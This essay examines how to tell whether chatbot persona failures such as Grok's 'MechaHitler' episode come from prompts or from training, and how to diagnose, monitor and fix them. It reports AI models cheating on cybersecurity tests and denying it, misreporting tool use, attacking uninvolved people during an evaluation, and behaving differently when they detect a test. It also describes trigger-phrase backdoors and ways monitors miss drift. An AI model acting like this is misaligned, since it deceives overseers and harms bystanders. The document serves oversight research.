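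Two of the three lifts in the table need careful interpretation. The +0.28 is the average for the two categories that moved most, whereas the 56% covers all 13, including plain geography. The misaligned models defended false claims of every kind, so that test partly measures general stubbornness. The +0.124 for character training is less reliable. Elsewhere the paper gives it as the gap between two groups of statements at layer 30, where the original probe did no better than chance on text in chat format. At layer 56, the layer used for the other figures, the gap was +0.201 with a probe retrained on the new model and +0.04 with the original probe. The case for putting character training in the middle therefore rests more on its behaviour than on its probe scores.

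### Testing the comparison

The study compared misaligned models, which had turned hostile, with prompted scientists and statesmen such as Darwin, who is not a hostile persona. It also used different statements for each group: outdated beliefs for the prompted personas, and claims such as atrocity denial for the misaligned models. A prompted Nazi might show a large lift on Holocaust denial, and a misaligned model might show none on the existence of the aether.

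A prompt that tells the model it is Charles Darwin makes it obvious that the model is playing a part. Grok's prompt gave instructions about manner, telling it to match the tone of the thread and keep things engaging, but named no character. It is unknown whether a persona that arises this way leaves the model's representation of truth intact.

The researchers concede that the probe may track something other than truth, such as how plausible a sentence sounds. This matters because false beliefs that educated people once held are unusually plausible. They found that the direction separating these beliefs from other falsehoods was almost unrelated to the truth direction, which is reassuring but doesn't settle what the truth direction measures. The probe's score does predict behaviour a little. Persona fine-tuned models defended about 7% of statements that scored low and 27% of those that scored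 high.

The design is also flawed for comparing prompts with training, because the team left the persona's system prompt on when testing the fine-tuned and character-trained models. The figures for those models therefore reflect both the prompt and the new weights.

The missing experiment would take one model and one hostile character and produce it in four ways:

- a system prompt that describes the character;
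- Grok's discarded instructions together with hostile threads;
- fine-tuning on replies that the prompted model wrote;
- fine-tuning on bad medical advice.

The researchers would adjust each until hostile answers were about equally common, then score the same statements with the same probe, testing the trained models both with and without the prompt. If all four raised the score for Holocaust denial, hostility would be the explanation. If only the two trained versions raised it, the distinction between prompt and weights would hold after all. If only the medical advice raised it, the explanation would have to be how a model acquires its character, since the third method also changes the weights.

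The closest experiment to this one uses 90 harmless facts about Hitler, such as his birthplace and taste in music. *Weird generalization and inductive backdoors* (Betley and colleagues, 2025) showed that training on such narrow material can change a model's behaviour far outside it. Berczi, Kim and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the facts, and separately put some of them in the context without training, in *In context learning alone can induce weird generalisation* (2026). Both methods produced a model that claimed to be Hitler. In Llama, 32 facts in the context lowered the average alignment score on 38 mostly unrelated questions from about 91 to 74.

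Names of birds, German cities and Israeli dishes shift a model's persona when researchers train on them, but they had no effect when placed in the context, even with 90 examples. Berczi and colleagues suggest that the context can only bring out a character the model already knows well. When a reader asked whether the models were just playing along with an obvious game, the researchers agreed that personas from context are largely role-play, and said early experiments suggested that trained personas go deeper. They haven't yet published truth-probe results for the Hitler persona, which would provide much of the missing experiment.

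### Evil prompts beside harmful training

Li and colleagues found that models fine-tuned on harmful data behave worse on questions close to that data, and they tested whether models prompted to be evil do the same. Across four models trained on insecure code, the average correlation between a question's distance from the training data and the nastiness of the answer was −0.75. With an evil system prompt and no fine-tuning, it was −0.08, even though the prompted models were nastier overall. The researchers conclude that emergent misalignment isn't the adoption of a general evil persona.

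The conclusion is reasonable, but the contrast is less striking than it looks. The distances are measured from a dataset that the prompted models never saw, so there was little reason to expect those models to show a pattern. Their average also hides opposite correlations, −0.66 in one model and +0.69 in another. Training adds consistency, since all four trained models showed the same pattern.

In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) offered Gemma 3 27B pairs of tasks, recorded which it chose, and trained a probe to predict these choices from activations. The probe rated harmless tasks well above harmful ones for the ordinary assistant, but the order reversed under an evil prompt. The evil character thus used roughly the same representation of preference as the assistant, with different tasks ranked highest. The researchers found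 similar sharing among characters fine-tuned into a smaller Llama model, so this kind of overlap doesn't distinguish prompted personas from trained ones.

Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, propose that harmful training damages a model's general ability to play characters, which no prompt can do. They had four large models answer a 30-item questionnaire on moral values while playing each of 100 people, such as a tour guide who specialises in Himalayan plants, and repeated every question ten times.

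After training on insecure code, the models played their roles more crudely. GPT-4o originally gave the highest or lowest possible rating 19% of the time. This rose to 48% after training on secure code and 73% after training on insecure code. Answers also became less repeatable. After training on insecure code, GPT-4o's ratings varied by at least four points on a scale of 0 to 5 for 109 of 3,000 combinations of person and question, compared with two after training on secure code and none in the original model. General knowledge didn't decline detectably, so the training hadn't simply made the models less capable overall.

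Costa and Vicente then looked for the same narrowing inside one of the models, Qwen3-235B. They recorded its activations under 1,000 different role prompts and calculated the participation ratio, which counts how many directions the roles effectively spread across:

$$PR = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

Each $\lambda_i$ is the variance along one direction. If three directions have variances 4, 1 and 1, the ratio is 36/18 = 2, so the roles spread across about two directions. In the last layer, insecure training lowered the ratio by 10.5% from the original model, about 7 percentage points more than secure training did. Averaged over all layers, the difference between insecure and secure training was only half a percentage point.

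The collapse is partial, and fine-tuning of any kind causes much of it. On the questionnaire, repeatability fell by 60% after secure training and by 75% after insecure training.

When prompted to play villains such as a vengeful prison guard, the original models scored low on care and fairness. The insecure models, answering as themselves, mostly kept those scores high and also scored higher on loyalty, authority and purity. None of the eight villains tested produced this profile. The insecure models' profile looks more like a loss of discernment than malice.

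A prompt can't cause this sort of damage because it doesn't change the model's weights. An operator can tell a model to be a brute in one conversation and the Himalayan tour guide in the next, and the guide will be the same as usual.

### Acquired in training, activated by a prompt

Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, treat prompts and training as two stages of one failure. They use "character" for the lasting disposition a model picks up in training and "persona" for what shows in a given conversation. A model with a bad character can seem decent until some input brings that character out.

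To test this, they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B on malicious replies to ordinary questions, such as questions about health. They then gave the models harmful requests framed to suit a malicious character. Before the fine-tuning, these prompts got usable harmful material from Llama 1% of the time and never from Qwen. Afterwards, they succeeded 76% of the time with Llama and 81% with Qwen.

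In a second experiment, half of the training examples began with a trigger phrase and had malicious replies. The other half used the same questions without the phrase and had decent replies. The resulting models behaved almost normally without the phrase, but when it was present they turned malicious and their activations moved sharply along the persona direction for evil.

This failure needs both the new weights and the new prompt, so it is one of the cases that the simple definitions of instruction-induced and weight-level failures don't cover. An engineer who removed the prompt would see the bad replies stop and might blame the prompt alone, while someone who gave the same prompt to the original model would see no bad replies and blame only the training.

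It's less clear that the training created the disposition. Persona directions exist early in pretraining, so the fine-tuning may only have made an existing character easier to elicit. Betley and colleagues' Terminator experiment suggests this. They trained a model to behave like the protective Terminator of the later films, but it took on the murderous aims of the first film when they told it that the year was 1984. The training examples had taught the opposite, so the murderous version presumably came from what the model had learned about the films before fine-tuning.

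xAI and its critics may both be partly right about Grok. The July instructions may have activated behavior that earlier training had made easy to trigger. Su and colleagues' results make this plausible in general, but those results came from training on openly malicious text, and nobody has shown that xAI did anything similar.

### How long a persona lasts and how far it spreads

Persistence separates the two kinds of failure more cleanly than depth does. In the simple cases, where either the prompt or the weights are at fault but not both, the definitions lead one to expect the following:

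| Change | Bad prompt | Bad training |
|---|---|---|
| The operator restores the old prompt mid-conversation | The persona may continue for a while | The persona continues |
| A user starts a new conversation under the old prompt | It stops | It continues |
| Another product uses the same weights with its own prompt | It is absent | It is present, though the other prompt may hide it |
| The company releases a new model | It can return if the operator reuses the prompt | It can return if the same data or rewards are used |

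An accident with an AI agent called Paul illustrates the first row. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (Fraile Navarro, 2026) describes how Claude Opus 4.5, which had been given the Paul persona in a system prompt, began treating "Paul" as somebody else. The software had supplied that prompt only at the start of the session, so on every later turn the model had the conversation history but not the instructions to be Paul.

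Fraile Navarro reproduced the fault in 37 of 40 sessions in which the software left out the persona prompt after the first turn and then sent the agent between one and 15 automatic status checks. The fault did not appear in any of the 20 sessions that included the prompt on every turn. The agent also stayed in character in all 20 trials where a friendly human conversation full of details about Paul came before the prompt was left out. Restoring the prompt brought back the Paul persona in all ten attempts.

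A prompted persona can persist for a time in the transcript, but it can also disappear while the agent seems to be behaving normally. Of 18 agents that seemed to recover after the user corrected them, only one still identified itself as Paul when asked who was speaking. The other 17 went back to being Claude, the identity they had from training. These results come from small samples of one model in one set-up, but the differences are very large.

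Part of the persona persists in the model's stored computations as well as in the text. As a model writes, it stores intermediate results for earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. In *Where is the Mind?* (2026), researchers moved these stored values for the assistant's past replies in Qwen 3 32B by about 15% along the Assistant Axis, without changing the text. The model's next reply also shifted. This result is preliminary, and it is in slight tension with Lu and colleagues' finding that the latest user message matters far more than the persona's position a turn earlier.

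Trained personas persist better than prompted ones once the instructions are gone. In a ten-turn classroom simulation, *EduPersona* (2025) found that three models fine-tuned to play particular students kept their traits after the explicit prompts were removed. *Point of Order* (2025) compared fine-tuned and prompted speakers in long simulated public meetings. Between early and late turns, the average drift in how recognisable each speaker was came to 0.080 with fine-tuning and 0.128 with prompts alone, and fine-tuning was steadier in 12 of 18 comparisons. The advantage is modest, and none of the characters in these studies was malicious.

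More training also makes a persona harder to change by prompting. Berczi and colleagues filled the context of their Hitler-trained GPT-4.1 with questions and answers from an ordinary AI assistant. This recovered 68% of the lost alignment when the model had been trained for two passes through the data, but only 14% after five passes. Further training may still remove a persona that resists prompts. Wang and colleagues restored alignment in a misaligned model by fine-tuning it on a few hundred benign examples.

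A trained persona can also be narrow in scope. In another version of the Hitler model, the persona was tied to special tags in the text. Contrary examples with the tags reduced how often the model claimed to be Hitler from 60% to zero, while the same kind of examples without the tags raised it to 72%. A product that never used the tags would seldom show the fault, so anyone who tested only that product could easily blame the fault on a bad prompt in someone else's.

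This weakens the inference from xAI's statement that Grok's other services were unaffected. A bad prompt would explain why they behaved well, but so could a trained weakness that only the public bot's threads and instructions exposed.

### Prompts that end up in the weights

The effects of a bad prompt can persist after the prompt is deleted if someone trains a model on what it wrote under that prompt. They can also persist without training, as when Grok searched for its surname and found its old posts. If those posts had been in its training data, the joke in them would have been in its weights, and Grok could have repeated it without searching.

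Developers also do this on purpose. To distil a prompt into weights, they have a teacher model answer questions $x$ under instructions $s$, then train another model to give similar answers without the instructions:

$$p_{\theta'}(y \mid x) \approx p_{\text{teacher}}(y \mid s, x)$$

If training a model on a prompted teacher's replies works perfectly, the new model's outputs match the teacher's, but its persona remains without the prompt. Several of the trained personas described above began with replies from a prompted model. GPT-5 wrote Su and colleagues' malicious data under a prompt telling it to be an evil assistant. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the 300 Darwin replies while prompted to be Darwin, and character training begins with replies that a teacher model wrote under a constitution.

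Training a persona into a model doesn't automatically give it depth. In Sturgeon and colleagues' experiment, a Darwin persona fine-tuned on prompted replies backed down when challenged, while one produced by character training mostly didn't. Character training also contrasted the teacher's replies with the model's own and added self-descriptions, and the experiment doesn't show which difference mattered.

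Transfer can also happen unintentionally, as it did with the habit OpenAI's models developed of mentioning goblins. When the company searched the data for fine-tuning GPT-5.5, it found goblins, gremlins and other creatures, including raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. A tester who compared GPT-5.5 with and without its current instructions would not have found the Nerdy prompt that started the habit.

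## Finding the cause of a failure and monitoring for the next one

To find out whether a new prompt or new training caused a persona failure, an engineer has to rerun the failed conversations and vary one thing at a time. A company that has kept good logs can do this easily. It can run the same conversation on the same weights a thousand times, then change one line of the prompt and repeat the runs.

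### Replaying the conversations

In a replay, an engineer takes logged conversations that went wrong, cuts each one off just before the bad reply, and has the model regenerate that reply many times. The engineer counts the bad ones, usually with a second model as the grader, then restores the old prompt or loads the old weights and repeats the test on the same conversations.

The first run should change nothing. If the prompt and weights that failed in public don't fail at a similar rate in the replay, the replay is missing something, and later comparisons won't mean much. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI ran this kind of check in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They replay old ChatGPT conversations with an unreleased model to forecast how often it will misbehave. To find out where their forecasts went wrong, they also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations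 with GPT-5.4. Since the model and the conversations were the same, any gap between the replay and real use had to come from the replay software and its tools.

That gap caused most of their largest errors. One bad habit, "calculator hacking", is using a web browser tool as a calculator and presenting the result as a search. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns, but the actual rate was 35.2.

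Tools are the hard part of a replay because they return different results on different days. If an engineer replayed Grok's threads from 8 July 2025 a month later with live web search, the bot would find hundreds of articles about MechaHitler. The engineer therefore needs the search results the bot originally saw, or a good imitation of them. For coding agents, OpenAI uses a second model to simulate the tools' responses. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a test in which a judge tried to tell simulated sessions from real ones. At first, the simulated sessions fooled the judge only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the simulating model could consult the original code and a database of past tool results.

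The engineer should also cut the conversation before the first bad reply, since a bad reply left in the text can keep the persona going under the old prompt. OpenAI replays only one reply per conversation and found no meaningful gain from simulating more replies, but it was studying ordinary chats. A fault reinforced by the bot's own earlier posts, as xAI's explanation implies for Grok, may need longer replays.

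To find the line in a prompt that caused a failure, the engineer deletes lines one at a time, as xAI did. This method misses a line when another line has the same effect, so it makes sense to also add each suspect line on its own to the old prompt. Testing all 2,048 combinations of eleven lines, with 500 replies for each, takes about a million replies. That is a lot, but OpenAI's study covered 1.3 million conversations.

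Some of the effect of deleting a line from a system prompt may come from changing the text at all, rather than from losing the line's content. *Don't Change My View* (Kröger and Barkett, 2025) cites earlier work by Levin and colleagues in which even typing errors in a system prompt detectably shifted a model's outputs. Replacing the line with a harmless one of similar length is a useful control that helps to separate the two effects.

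### Two prompts and two models

The results of replays with swapped prompts and replays with swapped weights belong in one table. The rates below are invented. Each is the share of replies that a grader marks as hateful when the chatbot answers one fixed set of hostile threads.

| | Old weights | New weights |
|---|---|---|
| Old prompt | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| New prompt | 0.5% | 40% |

As before, $r(s, \theta)$ is the failure rate under prompt $s$ and weights $\theta$, and a prime marks the new version. The interaction measures how much the effect of the prompt depends on the weights:

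$$I = [\,r(s', \theta') - r(s, \theta')\,] - [\,r(s', \theta) - r(s, \theta)\,]$$

The new prompt adds 39.9 percentage points in the new model and 0.4 in the old one, so $I$ is 39.5 points. Nearly all of the failure comes from combining the new prompt with the new model. The prompt is the trigger, because the deployed model starts producing hateful replies when the prompt is added and stops when it is removed. The weights determine the model's susceptibility, which is how much damage that prompt can do.

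An engineer who looks only at the right-hand column will blame the prompt, and one who looks only at the bottom row will blame the new model. The top row is more worrying because the new model looks as safe as the old one until someone changes the prompt. A company that tests new weights only under its current prompt would miss the problem and release this model.

Percentage points can mislead, however. Suppose instead that the rates for the old and new weights are 0.1% and 2% under the old prompt, and 4.8% and 50% under the new one. The interaction is now (50 − 2) − (4.8 − 0.1), or 43.3 points, which is even larger than before. But the new prompt multiplies the odds of a hateful reply by about 50 in either model, and the new weights multiply them by about 20 under either prompt, so the interaction is zero on the logarithmic scale that Bigelow and colleagues used. In the first table, by contrast,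 the prompt multiplies the odds by 5 in the old model and by more than 600 in the new one.

The engineer should look for different things in the two examples. In the second, the new model is easier to push toward hatred, so other careless prompts will probably produce hateful replies too. The first suggests a link between this particular wording and these particular weights, like the trigger phrase that Su and colleagues trained into their models, and the engineer should look for that link in the training data.

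Percentage points are still the right unit for deciding what to do tonight. In the second example, restoring the old prompt cuts the failure rate from 50% to 2%, and restoring the old weights cuts it to 4.8%. Those reductions add up to about 93 points, more than the entire 50-point failure rate, so it makes no sense to call the prompt "60% responsible" or to assign it any other share.

The small numbers in such a table take the most work. With 1,000 replays per cell, rates of 0.1% and 0.5% amount to about one bad reply and about five, which could easily be luck. If $n$ replays contain no failures, the highest rate $p$ that is still reasonably compatible with the result satisfies

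$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so } p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Showing that a rate is below 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 clean replies.

xAI's ablation of July 2025 varied the prompt under one set of weights, so at best it filled in one column. A full table for Grok would need at least the model that ran the public bot before the weekend of 5 July, the one that ran it on 8 July (if they differed) and Grok 4.

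### What outsiders can run

xAI could fill in that table in a few days, assuming it has kept the old weights. Outsiders have the threads and the discarded instructions, but not Grok's old weights, the search results it saw or its activations.

Researchers often lack the prompt too. Kröger and Barkett could not test the altered prompt behind an earlier Grok incident because xAI never published it. An API lets customers change the system prompt, but the provider may add its own text and usually decides when to retire an old model. Open-weight models have none of these obstacles, which is one reason so much of the laboratory evidence comes from Qwen and Llama.

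Outsiders also lack realistic conversations to replay. WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, is a partial substitute. When OpenAI used 100,000 of these conversations in place of its private logs, its forecasts of failure rates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. In a more detailed analysis, 95% of the WildChat forecasts fell within a factor of about 11 (1.04 orders of magnitude) of the true rate. That is accurate enough to detect a failure that has become a hundred times more common, but not one that has doubled. WildChat also consists of private chats, whereas Grok failed in public threads full of people trying to provoke it.

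### Asking the chatbot

Users and journalists often ask the chatbot what went wrong. Its answer may be a useful lead about the text of a prompt, because a chatbot can sometimes repeat what is in its context, which is how users obtained Bing's instructions in 2023. But the answer is poor evidence about causes, because the model has no access to its own history and generates an explanation like any other text, by continuing the conversation plausibly.

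Models with trained-in faults aren't much better at describing them. Half of the misaligned models that Weckauff and colleagues tested always identified themselves as aligned. A preliminary look at the models' activations suggests how this is possible. In every model, the direction that tracked harmful behaviour was nearly perpendicular to the direction that tracked the model's self-assessment, so training could change one without changing the other. The models also rated their own harmful answers as milder than an outside judge did, even when shown the answers.

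More capable models have the same weakness. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that every model examined tried to cheat at least sometimes in AISI's cybersecurity tests, for example by attacking the test software instead of solving the problem. When AISI asked about it afterwards, the models didn't reliably admit to cheating, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating either. AISI says some of this may be honest misunderstanding of the rules, but an investigator who relied on the answers would still be misled.

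During an AISI evaluation in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task, by tampering with software they might use. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, re-ran the situation in simulated copies. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently went ahead with attacks that, when asked directly, it said would harm real people. The same weights produced the answers and the attacks, but in different contexts. The investigators learned more from re-running the situation than from the model's account of it, and this lesson also applies to diagnosing persona failures, although the incident was not one in the usual sense.

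### Catching a changed prompt

Prompt failures should be easier to prevent than trained-in ones, because a prompt is a short text that people can read. Version control records who changed which line and when. Together with a rule that a second person must approve each change, it would have been the natural defence against the unauthorised edits that xAI blamed in February and May 2025.

Many companies build the prompt from pieces when a user writes. One program supplies the main instructions, another adds the date and the user's settings, and a third adds the thread or the search results. According to xAI, the discarded lines behind July's failure entered the prompt this way and bypassed the published prompt file, so that file alone would not have been enough to find the cause.

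To be able to replay a reply, the company should log the prompt as the model received it, after every program had added its part, along with the version of the weights, the search results and the settings that control random sampling. Such logs contain private conversations, so a company needs rules about who may read them. For its replays, OpenAI used only conversations from people who allow their data to improve its models, and removed identifying details first.

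Software can check the log even when nobody is reading it. One simple method uses a hash, a short string computed from a text that changes if even one character of the text does. The company hashes the fixed parts of every assembled prompt and raises an alarm when the result isn't on the approved list. Dates and user names have to be removed first, or every prompt would set off the alarm. A check like this could have caught the discarded lines in Grok's prompt at the first reply, about 16 hours before xAI shut the bot down.

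The company can use the hash to detect that a prompt has changed, but not to tell whether the change is dangerous. July's lines looked harmless, so the company has to see how the model responds to a new prompt. In a staged release, a small share of users gets the new prompt first. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the new prompt produces a hateful reply in half of all hostile threads, and that one thread in 1,000 is hostile. The overall rate is then one reply in 2,000, and by the formula above, it takes about 6,000 replies to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one hateful reply. A busy bot writes that many quickly, but a person or a program has to check them all.

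Even a small trial of a bot that posts in public can produce a screenshot that spreads widely. It is safer to generate replies under the new prompt without posting them, or to replay old threads. These should include the worst threads in the archive, because a prompt that tells the bot to match the tone of a conversation will pass any test made up of polite conversations.

### Catching a changed model

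Nobody can read weights as they would read a prompt, so checks on a new model have to rely on its behaviour or activations. OpenAI uses fixed tests, monitoring during training and deployment, and adversarial auditing, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. Its *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes what each can reveal and where it falls short. Fixed tests can find only what their designers thought to measure, which is why they missed GPT-4o's flattery.

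Replaying real conversations with the new weights covers more situations. Williams and colleagues tested this method across several releases. The replays correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of the 13 cases where the real rate of a kind of disallowed content had moved by a factor of at least 1.5. OpenAI's set of deliberately difficult prompts was right in 7 of the 13. However, across all 20 kinds of misbehaviour tracked in GPT-5.4, the replays did not reliably beat a simple forecast that the new model would behave just like the last one. They were closer for 11 of the 20, which is hardly better than chance.

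Replays can also turn up failures that nobody had listed. OpenAI found that an automated search through the replayed answers would have caught calculator hacking, the only new kind of misalignment it identified in the period, before GPT-5.1 came out. The method can't be expected to measure anything rarer than about one message in 200,000. And if the company replays conversations only under the current prompt, it learns nothing about how the new model will react to future prompts, as the first table above illustrates.

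Models increasingly recognise tests, which makes all of this less trustworthy. A model that behaves well because it has noticed a test may behave differently with the public. AISI, which tests frontier models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make these models possible to monitor are weakening. The technical paper behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI expected.

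This seems to happen often. Anthropic reported that in 43% of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, internal readings linked the model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice it made, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. The post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites these figures and criticizes Anthropic for giving almost no estimate of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse.

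That complaint is fair, because models can behave better or worse in tests than in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings and restrictions in safety tests and in similar real work. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for substantially improved the results if the description was right and substantially worsened them if it was wrong. The gaps between tests and real work were largest for the models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly. A bad score before release may therefore overstate a fault, just as a good score may hide one.

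Real conversations help here too. GPT-5.2 labeled 5.4% of genuine ChatGPT traffic and 5.1% of replayed traffic as looking like tests, so it apparently couldn't tell the two apart. It labeled nearly 100% of conventional tests that way.

A developer can also compare the activations of the old and new models on the same questions. For each model they trained on bad medical, legal or security advice, Vetter and colleagues trained a second model on good advice about the same subject. Subtracting one model's activations from the other's removes the changes that any training on that subject would cause. Even so, more than half of the 200 features that had risen most for each subject had no obvious connection to alignment and concerned things like the layout of a conversation or particular words. The comparison gives an engineer a list of candidate features, but someone still has to steer with each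 one to find out whether it has any effect.

After release, the most basic precaution is to ask the model the same question many times. If it gives a harmful answer 5% of the time, a single try will usually miss it, but ten tries have about a 40% chance ($1 - 0.95^{10}$) of producing at least one. Weckauff and colleagues warn that evaluations with few samples may understate how harmful a model is. A company comparing versions must use the same number of tries for each, or the version it tested more will look worse.

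### Detecting a change from outside

Kröger and Barkett published a method in September 2025 for outsiders who can see only a chatbot's answers. It tests whether the answers have changed, not whether they are biased, using a statistical procedure that Levin and colleagues designed to detect stolen system prompts.

The auditor begins with five open questions on a sensitive subject. Kröger and Barkett told GPT-4o to write them so that they would reveal a person's outlook without asking for it directly. One of the religious questions is how the listener usually feels when a public figure thanks God or quotes scripture in a speech. The auditor asks the chatbot each question several times and repeats this at a later date.

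A separate model then turns each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that similar answers get similar lists. Averaging the embeddings gives $\mu_1$ for the first batch and $\mu_2$ for the second, and their cosine similarity measures how alike the batches are:

$$s_{\text{obs}} = \frac{\mu_1 \cdot \mu_2}{\lVert \mu_1 \rVert \, \lVert \mu_2 \rVert}$$

Two batches of answers from an unchanged chatbot will differ a little, because the answers are random draws. To find out how much difference to expect, the auditor pools the two batches of answers to each question, splits them at random into two new batches and recomputes the similarity. The auditor repeats this many times, and the p-value is the share of these shuffles in which the similarity is at or below $s_{\text{obs}}$. If the p-value is below 0.05, the auditor concludes that something has changed.

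The method worked very well on the changes Kröger and Barkett tried. Some of their altered prompts gave the model a religion. Others made it sympathise with a conspiracy theory, such as the claim that NASA faked the Moon landing, and told it not to mention this sympathy. The test questions for these prompts were about general politics, and none were about the conspiracy.

| Change to the system prompt | Model | Correct verdicts |
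|---|---|---|
| Religious outlook | GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o | 95% each |
| Religious outlook | Claude Sonnet 4 | 98% |
| Hidden conspiracy belief | GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 | 98–100% |
| Conservative Christian version of Grok 4's real prompt | Grok 4 | 100% |

These figures include pairs of batches with no change between them, and the method raised a false alarm on only 5 of 196 such pairs. The Grok result is encouraging because the prompt was long and realistic, but it comes from repeated tests of a single, heavily altered version.

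An auditor who used the method every day would need a stricter threshold. Testing ten subjects a day at a threshold of 0.05 would produce about 180 false alarms a year, even if the chatbot never changed. Kröger and Barkett acknowledge this problem, and statisticians have standard corrections for it. Trivial changes are harder to deal with, because if a typing error in the prompt can detectably shift the answers, an alarm doesn't mean that the chatbot's politics have changed.

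The procedure does not identify the cause of a failure. It compares two sets of answers, and anything that changes the answers can trigger it, including a new prompt, new weights, different search results or different sampling settings. Kröger and Barkett tested only prompt changes, and mention fine-tuning and retrieved text as cases for later work.

An outsider can narrow down the cause by putting the same questions to the public chatbot and to the model's API with a fixed system prompt. If only the public chatbot's answers have shifted, the likely cause is its prompt or the code around it. If both have shifted on the same day, new weights are the better guess. Neither inference is safe if the company runs different models in the two places, as xAI may have done in July 2025. The choice of questions also matters. An auditor who asked Grok about national identity and global cooperation on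 8 July might well have detected a change, but would have needed to test hostile threads to learn what kind.

### Watching the activations

A company can monitor its own model more directly by measuring its activations along a persona direction while it answers users. With $h$ for the average activation over a reply and $v$ for the direction, the reading is

$$m = \frac{h \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

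One activation monitor could catch both kinds of failure, because bad prompts and bad training tend to push activations in the same few directions. Its operators don't need to know in advance which will go wrong, or to list forbidden words. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system that already uses activation probes as the first of several layers for monitoring the company's own AI agents, with model-based reviewers and people in later layers. That system looks for unauthorised actions rather than changes of character.

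The best measurements of how a persona moves during ordinary use come from Lu and colleagues. They had three frontier models play users and hold 100 conversations on each of four subjects with each model under study. The models under study had no system prompt. Emotional conversations could cause serious drift. In one with a distressed user, Llama 3.3 70B moved so far from the Assistant end of the axis that it encouraged suicidal thoughts.

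The content of the user's latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only 10% of the variation in how far that reply had moved from the previous one. The model stayed in its usual character when users asked for a checklist or a technical explanation, but not when they demanded that it stop hedging and describe its inner experience. Anyone monitoring the model should therefore expect readings to jump between messages even when nothing is wrong.

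A single low reading is weak evidence of a failure because many low readings are harmless. The user may have asked for a ghost story, for example. In a hypothetical case where one reply in 10,000 is part of a real failure, and the monitor catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, fewer than one flag in 100 would be genuine. A normal reading is fairly reassuring, though, because Lu and colleagues found that replies near the Assistant end were very rarely followed by harmful ones.

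Averages are much more sensitive than single conversations. If a new prompt shifts every reply by a tenth of the usual spread between replies, nobody could see it in one conversation, but the average over 10,000 replies would move by ten times its margin of random error. The average alone doesn't show whether the prompt or the weights caused the shift, so the company has to compare the timing with its log of changes. A jump when the prompt changed points to the prompt, and a jump on the day of a model update points to the weights, provided that the company didn't do both at once.

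An average over all replies would miss a failure like Grok's. If only one thread in 1,000 is hostile, even a huge shift in those threads barely changes the average. The monitor has to group replies by conversation type or count extreme readings separately. It should also track several directions, because the Assistant Axis alone doesn't distinguish an angel persona from a demon persona.

Lu and colleagues computed the axis separately for each model, and a direction found in one version may not fit the next after new training. Training can rotate the direction, as it apparently did with the truth direction in Sturgeon and colleagues' character-trained models. If the old and new directions have a cosine similarity of 0.7, a monitor that still uses the old one will record only 70% of a shift along the new one. Training can also change the normal level and spread of the readings, so that they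 cross an old threshold constantly or never.

Recalibrating the monitor after each round of training means extracting the direction again and measuring what is normal for the new model. If the training damaged the persona, the recalibrated monitor will treat the damaged persona as normal and raise no alarm. The engineer can catch this by running the same saved conversations through both versions of the model before resetting the monitor, and taking readings along both the old and new directions. Because the text is identical, any difference between the versions comes from the weights. A large shift towards "evil" is a reason to hold the release, even if the recalibrated monitor later shows nothing unusual.

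## Fixes for prompt failures and for training failures

The quickest fix for a persona failure is to change the prompt, whether or not the prompt caused it. xAI and OpenAI both did this within hours of noticing a problem. Fixes to the weights are slower, and most of the ones researchers have tested leave a fault that a later prompt can trigger.

| Fix | What it changes | When it takes effect | What it leaves in place |
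|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting or adding prompt lines | The instructions | With the next reply | Weights that reacted badly to the old lines |
| Rollback | The weights, back to an earlier version | Within about a day for GPT-4o | Any fault the earlier version had |
| Corrective training | The weights | After another training run | Bad habits tied to particular cues |
| Prevention during training | What the weights learn | In the next model trained | Often a cue that brings the behaviour back |
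| Activation capping | The activations | Once the company has measured their normal range | The prompt and the weights |

### xAI's remedies and their record

A prompt edit takes effect quickly because nobody has to update the model itself, as Lucas Hansen of the nonprofit CivAI told Fortune in July 2025. This is also true of bad edits. The unauthorised lines added in February and May 2025 reached the public because one employee could change the prompt alone, so xAI's first fixes changed who could see and edit the prompt. It made the prompt public after the May incident, according to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). International Business Times UK reported that xAI also introduced extra review and 24-hour monitoring after its earlier incidents.

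Publishing and reviewing prompts are sensible defences against a careless or rogue editor, but they did not prevent the July failure, because the discarded instructions bypassed the published file. In the statement Engadget reprinted, xAI said it noticed the bad replies on the morning of 8 July and began investigating immediately, but it left the bot running until mid-afternoon. It then removed the old code, published the new prompt and "refactored the entire system to prevent further abuse". The refactoring could be the most valuable of these steps if it stopped other stray instructions from getting in the same way, but xAI did not explain in the statement what it involved.

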